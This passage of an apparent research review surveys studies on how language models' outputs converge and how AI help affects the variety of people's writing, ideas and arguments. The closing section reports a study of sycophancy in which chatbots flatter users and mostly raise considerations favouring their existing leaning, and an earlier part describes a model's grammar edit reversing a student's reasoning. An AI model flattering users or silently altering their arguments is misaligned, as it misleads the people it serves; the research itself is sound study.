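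Schaeffer and colleagues found this study's 0.8 threshold too lenient because answers with different ideas often pass it, and they raise a similar problem with another of its results. Jiang and colleagues took the 50 most similar answers to each request and found that they came from about eight of the 25 models on average. The 50 answers would all come from one model if every model had its own distinctive answer, and from about 22 if the models were interchangeable. Eight is closer to one than to 22, so the models' answers overlap without being identical.

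The best-known example in *Artificial Hivemind*, metaphors for time, is an extreme one. Schaeffer and colleagues relabelled 2,150 of the original metaphors and found that 90.2% used a river. But when they tried 12 topics on newer models, time was one of the topics with the least varied answers.

Jiang and colleagues had no human answers to compare with. Wenger and Kenett (2025), in *We're Different, We're the Same*, gave three creativity tests to 102 people and 22 models. Their main comparison used seven models from different companies: Jamba 1.5 Large, Gemini 1.5, Command R Plus, Llama 3 70B, Mistral Large, GPT-4o and Phi 3 medium. The table gives the average distance (one minus the cosine similarity) between two respondents' answers.

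| Task | Models | People |
|---|---|---|
| List creative uses for a common object | 0.46 | 0.74 |
| Write a chain of words from a starting word | 0.53 | 0.84 |
| List ten unrelated words | 0.67 | 0.82 |

Individually, the models' answers scored about as high for originality as the people's. Some of the difference in variety came from format. When Wenger and Kenett kept only one-word uses for the objects, the distances between answers were 0.71 for models and 0.85 for people, a gap about half the original size. Answers from five versions of Llama were on average no more alike than answers from unrelated companies' models.

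*CreativityNeuro* (2026) had six models from the Llama, Phi and Qwen families list unrelated words, and "galaxy", "quasar" and "xylophone" were among the 30 most common in each family. A person who asked a second model for a fresh list could easily get some of the same words again.

### Whether newer models are more alike

Patel, Crossman and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?*, compared 68 models from 12 providers, released between March 2023 and July 2026. They measured the distance between answers from different providers' models of about the same age. The distance fell from about 0.50 to below 0.40 for uses of common objects, but only from about 0.34 to 0.32 for the 100 requests from *Artificial Hivemind*.

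Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, suggest that this trend depends on the measure. They tested 18 models: three generations each of Gemma, Qwen, OLMo, GLM and Granite, plus DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and GPT-5.4 Nano. For each of 25 measures, they compared the distance between models with the distance between one model's own answers:

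N = (D_random − D_between) / (D_random − D_within)

D_random is the distance between randomly paired answers, mostly to different requests. N is 1 if two models' answers are as close as two answers from the same model, and 0 if they are no closer than random pairs. The models give similar content in different words. For the usual vector comparison of whole answers, the distance was 0.895 for random pairs, 0.176 for different models and 0.101 for the same model, so N was 0.905. N was 0.341 for exact overlap in wording and only 0.115 for the way answers open.

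Between 2024 and 2026, the distance between different models' answers fell by 10% when whole answers were compared, in line with Patel and colleagues' findings. But it rose by 9.6% when Qiu and colleagues matched the answers sentence by sentence. The sentence measure correlated better with people's ratings of whether two answers meant the same thing (0.61, against 0.42 for the whole-answer measure). Newer models' answers may therefore be more alike in general theme but less alike in their specific points, which matter more for argument.

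The trend is clearer for repetition within a model. It changed significantly on 22 measures, and on 17 of them a model's answers became more alike. Qiu and colleagues used only small or lightweight models, and the data from Patel and colleagues stop in July 2026, so the largest models of late 2026 could behave differently.

### Why the answers converge

According to *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026), many developers probably train their models on overlapping collections of web pages, such as those derived from the public archive Common Crawl. If most web pages about hygiene recommend moderation, every model will learn that moderation is the likely recommendation.

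After the first stage of training, a model's answers are still quite varied. Most of the narrowing comes later, when developers turn the model into an assistant that gives the likely answer almost every time. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, followed this process in Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published its intermediate versions. The researchers gave each version 15 kinds of task, took 16 answers per prompt, and measured how much the answers differed.

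| Version of Olmo 3 | Change after imitation | Change after preference training | Change after reward training | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think, which reasons before it answers | −62% | −4% | +4% | 38% |
| Instruct, which answers directly | −38% | −23% | −5% | 34% |
| RL-Zero, which skips the first two steps | none | none | −7% | 93% |

In the imitation step, developers train the model on examples of good answers, often written by other models. Olmo 3 Think was trained on about 2.3 million examples from just two models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, and lost 62% of the variety in its answers. It lost even more, 78%, on questions about contested values, where a range of answers matters most. Olmo 3 Instruct started from this version of Think, but further training on broader data, including answers from three GPT models, restored some of the variety. Karouzos and colleagues think the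 two models differ because so few models wrote the examples for Think.

Some of the lost variety consisted of mistakes. When Karouzos and colleagues counted only correct answers, 38% of the loss remained on a set of short programming problems and 83% remained on a test of following precise instructions.

Different companies' models can also become alike if they are trained to imitate the same other models. Jiang and colleagues suggest this as a possible reason for the overlap between companies, though the companies don't publish enough for anyone to check. Models can also imitate each other by accident, because developers collect training text from the web and, as Argus Lab's *AI and creativity* (2024) points out, more and more of that text comes from AI. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) describes work by Hamilton and Mimno, who linked one open model's stock story pattern,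 involving the name Elias and a lighthouse, to 3,053 stories in its later training data.

In preference training, people compare pairs of answers, and developers train the model to produce the kind people prefer. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that raters tend to favour answers that the untuned model already considers likely, even when the alternatives are equally correct. Collecting more ratings doesn't remove this bias, because it only gives a more precise measurement of the same preference.

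The training method then exaggerates whatever the raters prefer. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) proves that when groups of people disagree, the model gives the majority's choice far more often than the share of people who prefer it. The standard method rewards preferred answers and penalises the model for moving away from its starting point. If β is the strength of the penalty, the best solution gives an answer y the probability

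π(y) ∝ π₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β)

where π₀(y) is its probability before this training and r(y) is its reward. Suppose two arguments start out equally likely and 60% of raters prefer the first. The usual reward model sets the difference in reward to ln(0.6/0.4), so the odds in favour of the first argument become 1.5^(1/β). If β is 1, the model gives it 60% of the time. If β is 0.1, a common setting, the odds are about 58 to 1, and the model gives it 98% of the time. A modest majority among raters has become near-unanimity in the answers.

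Kim and colleagues found the same kind of preference in automatic evaluators, some of which developers use in place of human raters. They compared essays that made the same main argument as others with essays that made a unique one. When people had written the essays, two evaluators trained on human preferences favoured the common argument in 75% and 67% of debates. An evaluator that scored the quality of arguments favoured it in 62%, so common arguments may score higher partly because they are better.

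Preference training also makes different models' answers more alike. Qiu and colleagues compared OLMo 3 with Tülu 3 and found that the distance between the two models' answers fell from 0.252 after imitation to 0.172 after preference training. The Allen Institute for AI developed both models, so the effect might differ for models from rival companies.

### Prompts, sampling and personas

Asking models for originality makes their answers somewhat less alike. When Schaeffer and colleagues told 15 models to avoid clichés or the answer that most models would give, the most common idea's share of classifiable answers fell from 48% to about 35%, but the number of distinct ideas did not clearly rise. When Wenger and Kenett told models to be bold and promised them $200 for the highest score, the distance between the models' lists of uses rose from 0.46 to 0.58, still well below the 0.74 between people's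 lists. Telling the models to be bland and unoriginal also raised it, to 0.49, so some of the gain may come from any unusual instruction. *IDEAFix* (2026) found that prompts designed to break habits of thought made individual ideas more novel, but all the models still tended to propose digital and technological solutions.

Changing a model's sampling settings adds less variety. A model picks each token at random according to its probabilities, and raising a setting called temperature makes unlikely tokens more common. Yao (2026), in *More Is Not More*, raised it from 0.7 to 1.0 for 100 opinion questions and found almost no effect on the variety of opinions. Jiang and colleagues tried min-p sampling, which combines a high temperature with a cut-off for very unlikely tokens, and 61.2% of pairs of answers still had a similarity above 0.8. Schaeffer and colleagues object that the human evaluations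 used to support min-p never showed that it increases variety, so its failure is weak evidence about other methods.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a different approach, verbalized sampling, in which the model lists perhaps five answers with a probability for each and software then draws one at random. The random draw matters because users who choose from the list themselves may all prefer the most familiar answer.

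Yao tested simple prompts on seven models, including versions of Gemini, Kimi, Qwen and GPT, and found that personas increased the spread of opinions the most. Giving the model an occupation in one sentence, such as elementary school teacher, increased the spread about 2.5 times as much as the best alternative, assigning a personality trait. Adding age, race and location did not reliably help and sometimes reduced variety. Using more personas helped more than making them more detailed. When Yao divided 20 personas into four groups, between 59% and 82% of the kinds of opinion in one group were missing from another, compared with about 30% expected by chance.

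Yao's measures show the range of opinions, not whether real people hold them. A researcher can ask a model one question using 20 personas, but an ordinary user asks once, so variety across users would depend on how much they say about themselves. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, even when the model was given a full sketch of the writer, its supporting arguments were less than half as distinctive as human ones.

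### Training for variety

Developers can also change how models are trained. *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) surveys methods that keep good but rare answers among the preferred examples, train on many valid answers to the same prompt, or reward novelty. *Diverse Preference Learning* splits the training penalty in two, so developers can control how varied the answers are separately from how far the model moves from its starting point. This made stories more varied, with less loss of quality than raising the temperature. *CreativityNeuro* instead adjusts the internal weights of a finished model. On the unrelated-words task, each model's ten most common words made up about a quarter of its output before the adjustment, and ten percentage points less afterwards.

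*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse* found that models' answers don't inevitably become less varied. Depending on the model and the data, training by imitation can leave answers either less or more varied than the target, and further training can correct both errors. This correction requires a target, such as a record of how people's answers are distributed, and few contested questions have one.

These methods mostly work on one model at a time, but that could be enough. In the earlier illustration, the variety left in the population grew in proportion to the number of arguments the AI used equally often, even if every model offered the same arguments.

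Developers might not accept a model that keeps its variety. Karouzos and colleagues had another AI model compare stories by the Olmo 3 versions with those by the original, untuned model. Stories by the two narrowed versions won more than 97% of the time. Those by RL-Zero, which had kept nearly all its variety, won only about half the time, so a developer who went by these comparisons would release one of the narrowed versions.

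## What happens to people's writing and ideas when AI helps

People can use one of a language model's ten ideas, rewrite its draft or throw it away, so similar answers from different models don't necessarily make people's own work equally similar. To find out how much of the similarity carries over, researchers compare the work of people who had an AI's help with that of people who didn't.

Two early experiments found that AI help could make people's writing more alike. In 2023, Padmakumar and He had people write argumentative essays alone, with a basic language model, or with InstructGPT, a model tuned on human feedback. According to the summary in *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?*, the essays written with InstructGPT were more alike and less varied in vocabulary and content. A year later, Doshi and Hauser gave story writers ideas from an AI. *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative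 Writing?* reports that raters found the individual stories more creative, but the stories also resembled each other more.

### The average effect

In *Does generative AI make us think alike?*, De Rooij and Biskjaer (2026) combined 19 studies that compared people who used generative AI with people who did not. They define homogenisation as reduced diversity of meanings across users. *Generative AI Makes Creative Output More Homogeneous* (2026), a conference paper on the same analysis, reports a pooled effect of d = 0.334 across 61 measurements, so AI-assisted work was more alike by about a third of a standard deviation. If the scores follow a bell curve, a random piece of AI-assisted work would be closer to the rest of its group than a random unaided piece is to its own about 59% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect. De Rooij and Biskjaer call the effect small and found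 that publication bias did not explain it.

Dolan (2026) reports in *Real-world evidence shows generative AI is making human creative output more uniform* that the effect was strongest when people had to solve a defined problem, such as how to improve public transport. It was weaker when they listed creative uses for a paperclip, and the review found no clear differences between such open-ended lists, writing and visual art. Making a case against a tax is arguably more like the transport problem, since the arguments have to be about the tax. If so, the average may understate the effect on argument, but nobody has pooled enough studies of argument to check.

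A few of the studies compared essays and artworks published before and after the tools became common, and these also showed a small loss of variety. They are useful because laboratory experiments differ from ordinary writing in ways that could bias the result in either direction. Participants usually get the same prompt, which makes their work comparable but prevents them from choosing a subject. Outside the laboratory, two people who ask for help with a job application have different careers to describe, which should make their letters less alike. But an AI that also suggests what to write about could narrow the range of subjects, and an experiment with a fixed subject would miss this loss.

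The tasks are also short, often only minutes long, so people have little time to rework what the AI gives them. De Rooij and Biskjaer define homogenisation by meaning, but many of the studies measure it with text vectors, which also pick up shared style.

### Wording

In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026), 100 people wrote an essay on whether money leads to happiness. Forty-five worked without AI, and 55 could use GPT-4o-mini however they liked. Twenty-eight of the 55 used it lightly or for information, including 12 who refused to let it write any of their essay. The other 27 relied on it heavily. Compared with the people who worked without AI, these heavy users wrote essays with about half as many pronouns and rated them as less creative and much less in their own voice, but were about as satisfied with them.

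Participants chose how much to use the AI, so people with less to say about money may have relied on it more. A second part of the study avoids this problem. It used 86 essays about self-driving cars that students wrote in 2021, before ChatGPT. An expert had commented on each draft, and the student had then revised it. Abdulhai and colleagues gave the same drafts and comments to GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku.

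When revising, the students rarely changed their use of any part of speech by more than 5%. The models cut pronouns by 40% to 60% in a general revision, and by 31% to 56% when told to make only minimal edits. When the researchers plotted the essays by their text vectors, the students' revisions had moved the essays short distances in many directions, while all three models had moved them further and in much the same direction. The students had no chance to reject the models' edits, though, so these results don't show how many of the edits writers would accept.

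Writers can remove much of the shared wording that AI introduces by editing its drafts. In *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI* (Jo and Raghavan, 2026), 200 people wrote short stories, half of them with GPT-5-mini. Most of those with AI asked for at least one full draft, and the drafts were strikingly similar, often opening with "I woke up". After editing, the final stories overlapped in wording hardly more than unaided stories did, though they were still more alike by most of the vector-based measures. In a second study, 400 people wrote pitches for a digital camera, and the pitches written with AI still overlapped more in wording than the unaided ones. Each pitch had to describe a given set of features in at most 125 words, which left less room for rephrasing.

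Published research also gives little sign that vocabulary is narrowing. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (Kosch, Hedderich and colleagues, 2026) examined all 14,262 papers from a leading conference on human-computer interaction between 1982 and 2026, and found that vocabulary became more varied. Papers began to share more phrasing in 2021, before ChatGPT, but by 2026 shared phrasing had returned to its historical level. Kosch and colleagues did not know which authors had used AI, and they measured only style, so the papers' ideas could have become more alike without changing these figures.

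In *The Creative Link Between Words and Ideas is Weakening*, Moon, Kushlev and colleagues set out to test their hypothesis that language models make the surface of writing more varied but the underlying ideas more alike. They used the personal statements of 372,793 college applicants.

### Structure

*Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* has the most detailed evidence on essay structure, although no student in it used AI. GPT-5-mini rewrote 1,375 existing student essays, about car-free cities or the US Electoral College, three times, each with a different instruction. GPT-5 then scored the originals and rewrites from 1 to 5 on five structural features. The table shows how much the variance of each score, which measures how much the essays differed from each other, changed from the originals to the rewrites.

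| Feature | "Please improve" the essay | Strengthen the argument and add counterarguments | Rewrite it "in your own way" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Links between and within paragraphs | −78% | −68% | −69% |
| Departure from standard templates | −36% | −29% | −52% |
| Depth of reasoning | −47% | +89% | −52% |
| Number and integration of viewpoints | +30% | +4% | +46% |
| Movement between abstract and concrete | +36% | +41% | +31% |

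The loss of variety in the first row is mostly good news, because it came from disjointed essays disappearing. After the request to improve them, the third of essays with the weakest links rose from an average of 2.09 to 4.07, while the strongest third rose from 3.49 to 4.12. The loss in the second row is less welcome, because the most unusual essays became more conventional.

Depth of reasoning depended on the instructions given to the AI. A vague request improved nearly every essay modestly and by a similar amount. A specific request produced deeper reasoning on average, but the gains varied widely between essays. This pattern held for both topics, unlike the increases in the last two rows.

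These scores measure the form of an argument, not its content. Suppose GPT-5-mini added the same two counterarguments to half the essays about the Electoral College and none to the rest. The number of viewpoints would then vary more from essay to essay, even though half the essays would now have two more arguments in common. An increase in the table is therefore weak evidence that students would end up with more varied reasons. The experiment also used every rewrite in full, while a student might have kept only parts of it.

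### Reasons

In the essays about money and happiness, people who wrote without AI argued more from personal experience, while heavy AI users relied more on statistics and expert opinion. Kim and colleagues found a similar contrast between human essays and essays written entirely by models.

Replacing personal experience with statistics probably makes people's reasons more alike, because a model can give the same statistic to everyone who asks, while no two people have the same experiences. Abdulhai and colleagues did not test this directly, since they sorted the arguments by type and did not check whether different writers used the same statistics. The change may also improve an argument, because one person's experience is poor evidence about whether money makes people happy in general. But that experience may be the only thing the person can add to what others already know.

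The same paper looked at professional writing and found that AI-generated peer reviews gave different reasons from human ones. Reviewers for ICLR 2026, a major AI conference, were not allowed to generate their reviews with AI, but a detection tool classed 21% of the 75,000 reviews as AI-generated. Abdulhai and colleagues compared reviews of about 9,000 papers that each had one such review and one written by a person. The AI-generated reviews were 136% more likely to comment on whether others could reproduce the work and 84% more likely to comment on whether it would scale. The human reviewers commented more on clarity and relevance.

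Differences between papers can't explain the result, because both reviews were of the same paper. When one reviewer in five uses AI, a paper's reviews may cover a wider range of criteria than before, so the result isn't necessarily a loss of variety. The range would narrow if most reviewers used AI and the models kept raising the same points.

### Conclusions

The share of essays that neither affirmed nor denied that money leads to happiness was also 68.9% higher among heavy AI users than among people without AI. Whether this reduces variety depends on how common neutral essays were without AI. If 20% were neutral and the rest were evenly split between yes and no, the increase would make the three positions almost equally common and raise the order-two effective number from 2.8 to 3.0. If 30% were neutral, the increase would make about half of the essays neutral and lower the effective number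 from 3.0 to 2.6. In either case, some of the essays may not reflect what their writers think.

Models also push writing in directions other than neutrality. When they revised the essays on self-driving cars, the essays tended to become more favourable to the technology. One student had concluded that America was not ready, since "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons". Claude Haiku, asked only to correct the grammar, changed this to "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits". The edit kept a softened version of the student's conclusion but reversed the reason, which no longer supports it. A busy writer could easily miss such a change, and if many writers miss changes that lean the same way, their published opinions will converge without anyone having been persuaded.

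### One assistant or two

Kumar, Vincentius and colleagues (2026), in *Human Thinking under Plural LLM Assistance*, tested whether a second assistant protects variety. Each participant had five minutes to write an argumentative essay and another five to write a creative one. They worked with no AI, with one general assistant (either GPT-5.2 or Claude Opus 4.6), or with both models at once in different roles. For the argumentative essay, one model raised counterarguments and worked on persuasiveness, while the other dealt with logic and evidence. The assistants commented in at most 50 words at a time and were told to offer suggestions rather than solutions.

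To compare ideas instead of whole texts, the researchers had a language model extract three to five key points from each essay. They then measured the average similarity between different people's points on the same prompt.

| Help | Similarity of ideas | Gain in essay quality (scale of 1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.735 | – |
| One general assistant | 0.748 | 0.33 |
| Two assistants with different roles | 0.737 | 0.23 |

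Using one assistant made people's ideas more alike than using no AI (p = 0.033), while using two made no detectable difference compared with no AI (p = 0.95). But the direct comparison between one assistant and two was not statistically significant by the usual standard (p = 0.065), so the advantage of a second assistant is promising but needs to be replicated. Only 247 of the 419 participants recruited produced usable essays, probably because many of the others were automated accounts.

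The results of Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that most of the 0.735 may reflect the shared prompt. If so, the increase of 0.013 could be a larger part of the range over which ideas can vary than it looks.

The experiment also can't show why two assistants might help, because it changed the number of models and their roles at the same time. The roles seem the more likely reason, because different companies' models are so similar and personas varied the opinions so much in Yao's tests. A single model playing both roles might do as well and would be cheaper to provide. Either version has a drawback for the writer, since people with two assistants more often felt overwhelmed or confused.

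*Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation* (2025) also suggests that giving AI different roles can help. People who received one plot from a varied set of AI personas produced more diverse work than people without AI. Those who received five plots also produced more diverse work, but the difference was not statistically significant. The study was smaller than Doshi and Hauser's and is presented as a proof of concept.

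### When AI ideas add variety

In *How AI Ideas Affect the Creativity, Diversity, and Evolution of Human Ideas*, Ashkinaze, Mendelsohn and colleagues (2024) found that AI can make a group's ideas more varied without any special roles. More than 800 people each saw six example uses for an object such as a tyre, ranked them by creativity, and then submitted their own. In the comparison group, the examples came from the preceding participants, so ideas passed along a chain of 20 people. In the other groups, ChatGPT's ideas replaced a few or many of the human examples.

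People who saw many AI ideas submitted more varied ideas, though the individual ideas were no more creative. Variety also increased when the researchers pooled the ideas from all the chains, so the chains weren't just each becoming more varied in the same way. Seeing only a few AI ideas made little or no difference.

These results differ from those of the co-writing experiments because the comparison groups differ. People without AI work alone in the co-writing experiments, but here they had just read six ideas from people who had read each other's, and their ideas converged. On a scale where two unrelated ideas are about 100 points apart, the distance between their ideas fell by 0.39 points with each new participant, or about 7 points over a chain. When participants saw many AI examples, the distance stayed roughly level. The AI ideas brought in variants from outside a small group, as innovation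 does in the models of copying described earlier.

The participants also used AI differently. They saw its ideas among other people's, were not asked to develop them, and could not request a draft. People may treat an AI suggestion they see in passing as one more idea to build on or avoid, but if they start from an AI's draft, they have to work to depart from it.

AI can therefore reduce variety compared with people who think separately and increase it compared with people who copy each other. A student writing at home is closer to the first case, and a committee that has reached agreement through discussion is closer to the second. The committee benefits from the AI's ideas if they are new to it, so asking a model would add much less if every member had already asked the same one before the meeting.

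### Who plans and who edits

*What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* tested which part of the work a person should keep. Each story went through a plan, a draft and two rounds of review and revision. For some stories, a different person did each step. For others, GPT-4 Turbo did every step, and for the rest, people did one kind of task and the AI did everything else. The paper measured variety as the average distance between stories that answered the same prompt. Across the three versions of each story, variety averaged 0.53 when people did every step and 0.19 when the AI did.

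| The human's task | Distance between final stories |
|---|---|
| Reviewing the AI's drafts | 0.21 |
| Writing the first draft from an AI plan | 0.28 |
| Planning | 0.36 |
| Revising | 0.40 |

Reviewers added almost no variety to the stories, apparently because the AI mostly didn't follow their advice when it revised. First drafts by people were about as varied as AI drafts based on human plans, but they lost more of their variety as the AI revised them. Revisers added the most variety because they rewrote the text and nobody changed it afterwards, although their stories had the lowest average creativity score of the four groups. When people did the planning, the stories kept a good deal of variety with no obvious loss of quality. If the same is true of argument, essays will stay more varied when people choose the thesis and reasons and an AI writes them up than when people write in their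 own words from an AI's outline.

The study also shows that similarity scores can be misleading. When the AI revised its own stories, they became slightly less similar by this measure. But 44% of its changes were only paraphrases, and two separate chains had the same plot, about a researcher who treats a conscious AI as compensation for losing his daughter. Human revisers more often removed parts of a story or gave them a new function.

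An AI can also ask questions and leave the ideas to the person. In *Partnering with Generative AI* (2025), people's ideas were more diverse after an AI had questioned them than before. When an AI made suggestions instead, people's ideas for creative uses of objects became less diverse, but their ideas for new products stayed about as varied.

### Paying people to be original

Jo and Raghavan also varied the incentive. Half of the participants could earn a bonus for technical quality. The others were told to imagine a contest with thousands of entries, and only the most original submissions would earn a bonus. This gave the second group a reason to avoid what everyone else was likely to do, just as chess players can gain by surprising an opponent.

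Among people who wrote camera pitches with AI, those rewarded for originality produced more varied work on six of the seven vector-based measures. The difference was similar for stories, but with half as many participants it was not significant. The reward did not bring people with AI up to the variety of people without it in either study, and the more original work was somewhat weaker technically.

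The reward affected how much of the AI's text people kept more than it affected how often they asked for it. In the typical pitch, about 67% of short word sequences came from the AI when people were rewarded for originality, compared with 87% when they were rewarded for quality. In the story study, people who kept little of the AI's text wrote stories about as varied as those by people who had no AI. But they chose how much to keep, so they may have been more inventive from the start.

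People with more experience of AI tended to keep more of its text, which is a reason to doubt that users will learn on their own to avoid sounding alike. But Jo and Raghavan did not follow anyone over time, so the pattern could also mean that people who are happy with AI text use AI more often.

### After the help ends

*Human Creativity in the Age of LLMs* (Kumar, Jordan and colleagues, 2024) tested whether people's ideas become varied again as soon as they work alone, as they would if AI help affected only the text in front of them. Participants listed creative uses for everyday objects. In three practice rounds, one group saw seven ideas from GPT-4o for each object, another saw seven strategies for coming up with ideas, and a third had no help. After playing the video game Snake for a minute, everyone listed uses for a new object without AI.

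Neither kind of help made people more original or more productive in the final round, but people who had seen the strategies kept giving more similar ideas. This makes sense, because a strategy works for both a tyre and a bottle, while a list of uses for a tyre doesn't help much with a bottle. All the strategies came from one well-known brainstorming technique. A human teacher who taught it to a whole class might have had the same effect, but the experiment didn't test this.

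De Rooij and Biskjaer pooled the few studies that gave people new tasks after they had used AI, and found what they call preliminary evidence of the same carry-over. In the experiment with the strategies, the test came minutes after the help ended, when people could easily still have had the advice in mind, so it can't show whether their ideas would be more alike a month later.

Practising with AI can improve how well people later work without it. In another experiment in the 2026 paper on multiple assistants, people practised mathematics problems and then solved similar ones alone. Those who practised without AI got about 42% right. The figure was about 59% for those who practised with an AI tutor that gave hints, and about 65% for those who also had two AI "classmates" that made typical mistakes, though the difference between these two groups could be due to chance. Each problem had one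 correct answer, so a teacher would want students' answers to converge.

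## What happens when people argue with an AI

In the co-writing experiments, people could keep the AI's ideas and sentences. When people argue with an AI, it raises objections and they have to produce the arguments themselves. For example, a student preparing a case against a tax gives a reason, reads the AI's objection, and then has to defend the reason, revise it or find a better one. The finished essay is less likely to contain the AI's wording, but the AI still influences which points the student thinks about.

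*AI as a Sparring Partner* (Herrmann, 2026) defines a sparring partner as an AI that both cooperates with people and challenges them, at a level that is neither too hard nor too easy. Of the 297 papers Herrmann inspected, only 16 discuss the idea in depth. A sparring partner differs from a ghostwriter or assistant, although one program can switch between these roles. People can also spar with a program that wasn't designed for it, as players did when they trained against early chess computers. The experiments with language models range from devil's advocates, which contradict whatever a person says, to advisers, which comment on what the person is thinking of doing and may simply agree.

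### New reasons or the same replies

An AI that raises objections could make people's arguments more varied, because a reason that satisfies them may fail against the first objection and force them to look for another. People who never meet an objection have little cause to look further.

*Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration* (Han and Martelaro, 2026) studied 45 design students who redesigned a city website for reporting potholes, graffiti and similar problems. After a first draft, some students reviewed their work alone and others followed written steps for thinking about conflicts between residents, city staff and other groups. The rest faced an AI that raised four objections on behalf of such groups, let the student mark which were useful, and then raised four more. Students who faced the AI produced and discarded more ideas than those who followed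 the written steps, although both methods used the same framework. The AI's objections seem to have made students search for ideas more than instructions to imagine objections did.

The opposite prediction is that everyone will learn the same replies because they all face the same objections. Kim and colleagues found that models given only a debate question kept producing the same main argument. If models are as repetitive when they object, thousands of students will practise answering the same few objections.

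Suppose again that 100 people each know two arguments that nobody else knows, so the effective number of arguments is 200. An AI then raises the same five objections with each person. If each objection has one obvious reply, everyone learns the same five replies. The group now knows 205 arguments, but any two people share five of their seven. If people use all their arguments equally often, the order-one effective number falls to about 26. If everyone instead works out five replies that nobody else thinks of, it rises to 700.

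Whether students who argue with the same AI end up reasoning alike depends partly on how many good replies its objections have. Suppose a student argues against a tax and the AI objects that it pays for schools. The student could reply that another tax would raise the money more fairly, that the schools could spend less, or that the revenue mostly goes elsewhere. If an objection has only one good answer, students are more likely to learn the same reply, just as Go players who practise against the same engine learn the same move in a corner fight.

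### More arguments in each debate

The largest set of debates with an AI opponent is in *Voice-based debate with an AI adversary is associated with increased divergent ideation* (Jain and Wang, 2026), which analysed 957 debates by 203 business students at Columbia University. The debates covered 16 business cases, one of which was about what Netflix should prioritise. Each student took a position, the AI took the opposite one, and they argued by voice or by text.

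In Jain and Wang's study, students used about 263 more words per debate when they spoke than when they typed. They also repeated themselves more and covered a wider range of ideas. Spoken debates scored 1.40 points higher on the study's measure of that range, but only 0.18 points higher after an adjustment for length, so most of the difference came from students saying more. Jain and Wang compared each student's spoken and typed debates, which removes fixed differences between students. But students chose whether to speak or type, and they might have chosen to speak on days when they had more to say.

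Jain and Wang suggest that typing causes some of the homogenisation that people attribute to AI. Their study can't establish this, because it had no human-only comparison in which students debated another person or prepared alone. It also measured the range of ideas within each debate, not how much the students resembled one another, although with about 60 debates per case, the transcripts could be used to measure that too.

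The same problem affects a more carefully controlled study of group discussion. *LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions* (Vuk, Sarasua and Gilardi, 2025) reports two experiments with about 4,400 people in total. Groups of four or five spent ten minutes discussing whether healthcare should use AI. In some groups, a bot compared the discussion with a list of arguments compiled from a survey of 66 experts. Three times, it picked a missing argument at random and asked whether people had considered it.

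Without the bot, groups raised an average of 14.7 distinct arguments in the first experiment and 15.4 in the second. When the bot appeared as a moderator, they raised 16.2 and 17.4. These counts exclude the bot's messages, so people were either using its suggestions or responding to them with other arguments on the list. When the bot appeared as an ordinary participant, its effect on how many arguments each person used was clear in the first experiment but disappeared in the second.

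But all the groups drew on one list. As groups cover more of a fixed list, any two will tend to overlap more, so each discussion can become broader while the discussions become more alike. The count also ignored arguments that weren't on the list, including any that people invented. Vuk and colleagues acknowledge that the list left out fringe opinions, and suggest this as one reason people in groups with the bot tended to feel less well represented. Choosing the arguments at random is a good feature because it gives different groups different suggestions. An ordinary chatbot would more likely begin with the most familiar objection each time.

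*AI Use Conditions and Perspective Diversity in Ethical Decision-Making* (2026), a pilot study with 29 people, also scored each person individually. Those who had to use AI considered more perspectives on an ethical problem than those who could not use it. Their counterarguments were only slightly more varied, and that difference could easily be chance in so small a group.

### Thirty decisions with a flattering adviser

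Many chatbots flatter their users and agree with them more than they challenge them. This tendency, called sycophancy, could make people less alike. If an AI encourages savers to save and spenders to spend, the two groups should end up further apart than they began.

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, tested this with 1,510 US adults, who each made ten decisions from a set of 30. The decisions included how much of $3 to give a stranger, how to divide $1,000 between savings and a stock fund, and how much tax a hypothetical person owes. Participants first said which way they were leaning. They then either decided without help or talked to GPT-4o or GPT-5.2 for two and a half to four minutes. In half of the conversations, the AI had an extra instruction to help people feel confident in their leaning.

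To measure sycophancy, Conlon and Schwardmann listed 201 considerations, each favouring one side of a decision. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, read the 10,019 conversations and recorded which considerations the AI had raised. It also rated how far the AI agreed with the person and how much it flattered them, each on a scale from 1 to 9. Research assistants checked 160 conversations. Their judgements about which considerations the AI had raised matched the model's 79% of the time and each other's 73%.

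Even without the extra instruction, the AI was sycophantic. In each of the 30 tasks, it agreed with people and flattered them on average, and most of the considerations it raised supported their leaning. Yet people who had leaned in opposite directions made more similar choices after talking to it. The table gives the gap between their average choices, in standard deviations of the choices people made without AI.

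| | No AI | Standard AI | More sycophantic AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Considerations that supported the person's leaning | – | 62% | 77% |
| Gap between people who leaned opposite ways | 1.03 | 0.81 | 1.00 |
| Change from no AI | – | −0.22 | −0.03 |

The standard AI narrowed the gap by about a fifth, and both sides moved by similar amounts. The estimates pointed towards convergence in 25 of the 30 tasks, but only ten passed even a lenient statistical test. One task, deciding how much to pay for coffee, showed divergence by the same test. The effect did not differ significantly between kinds of task, but the estimate for moral questions was less than half the estimate for questions with a correct answer, and was too uncertain to rule out no effect.

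The figure of 0.22 may overstate the effect, because three of the tasks offered only two options. A person who leaned towards one could move only towards the other, so even random confusion would have made the groups look more alike. When Conlon and Schwardmann used people's certainty about these choices instead of the choices themselves, the effect fell to about 0.14, which was still statistically clear.

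People who lean the same way still choose different amounts, so the gap between the groups also accounts for only part of the variation in choices. If half the participants leaned each way and the spread within each half stayed the same, narrowing the gap from 1.03 to 0.81 would reduce the overall standard deviation by only about 5%.

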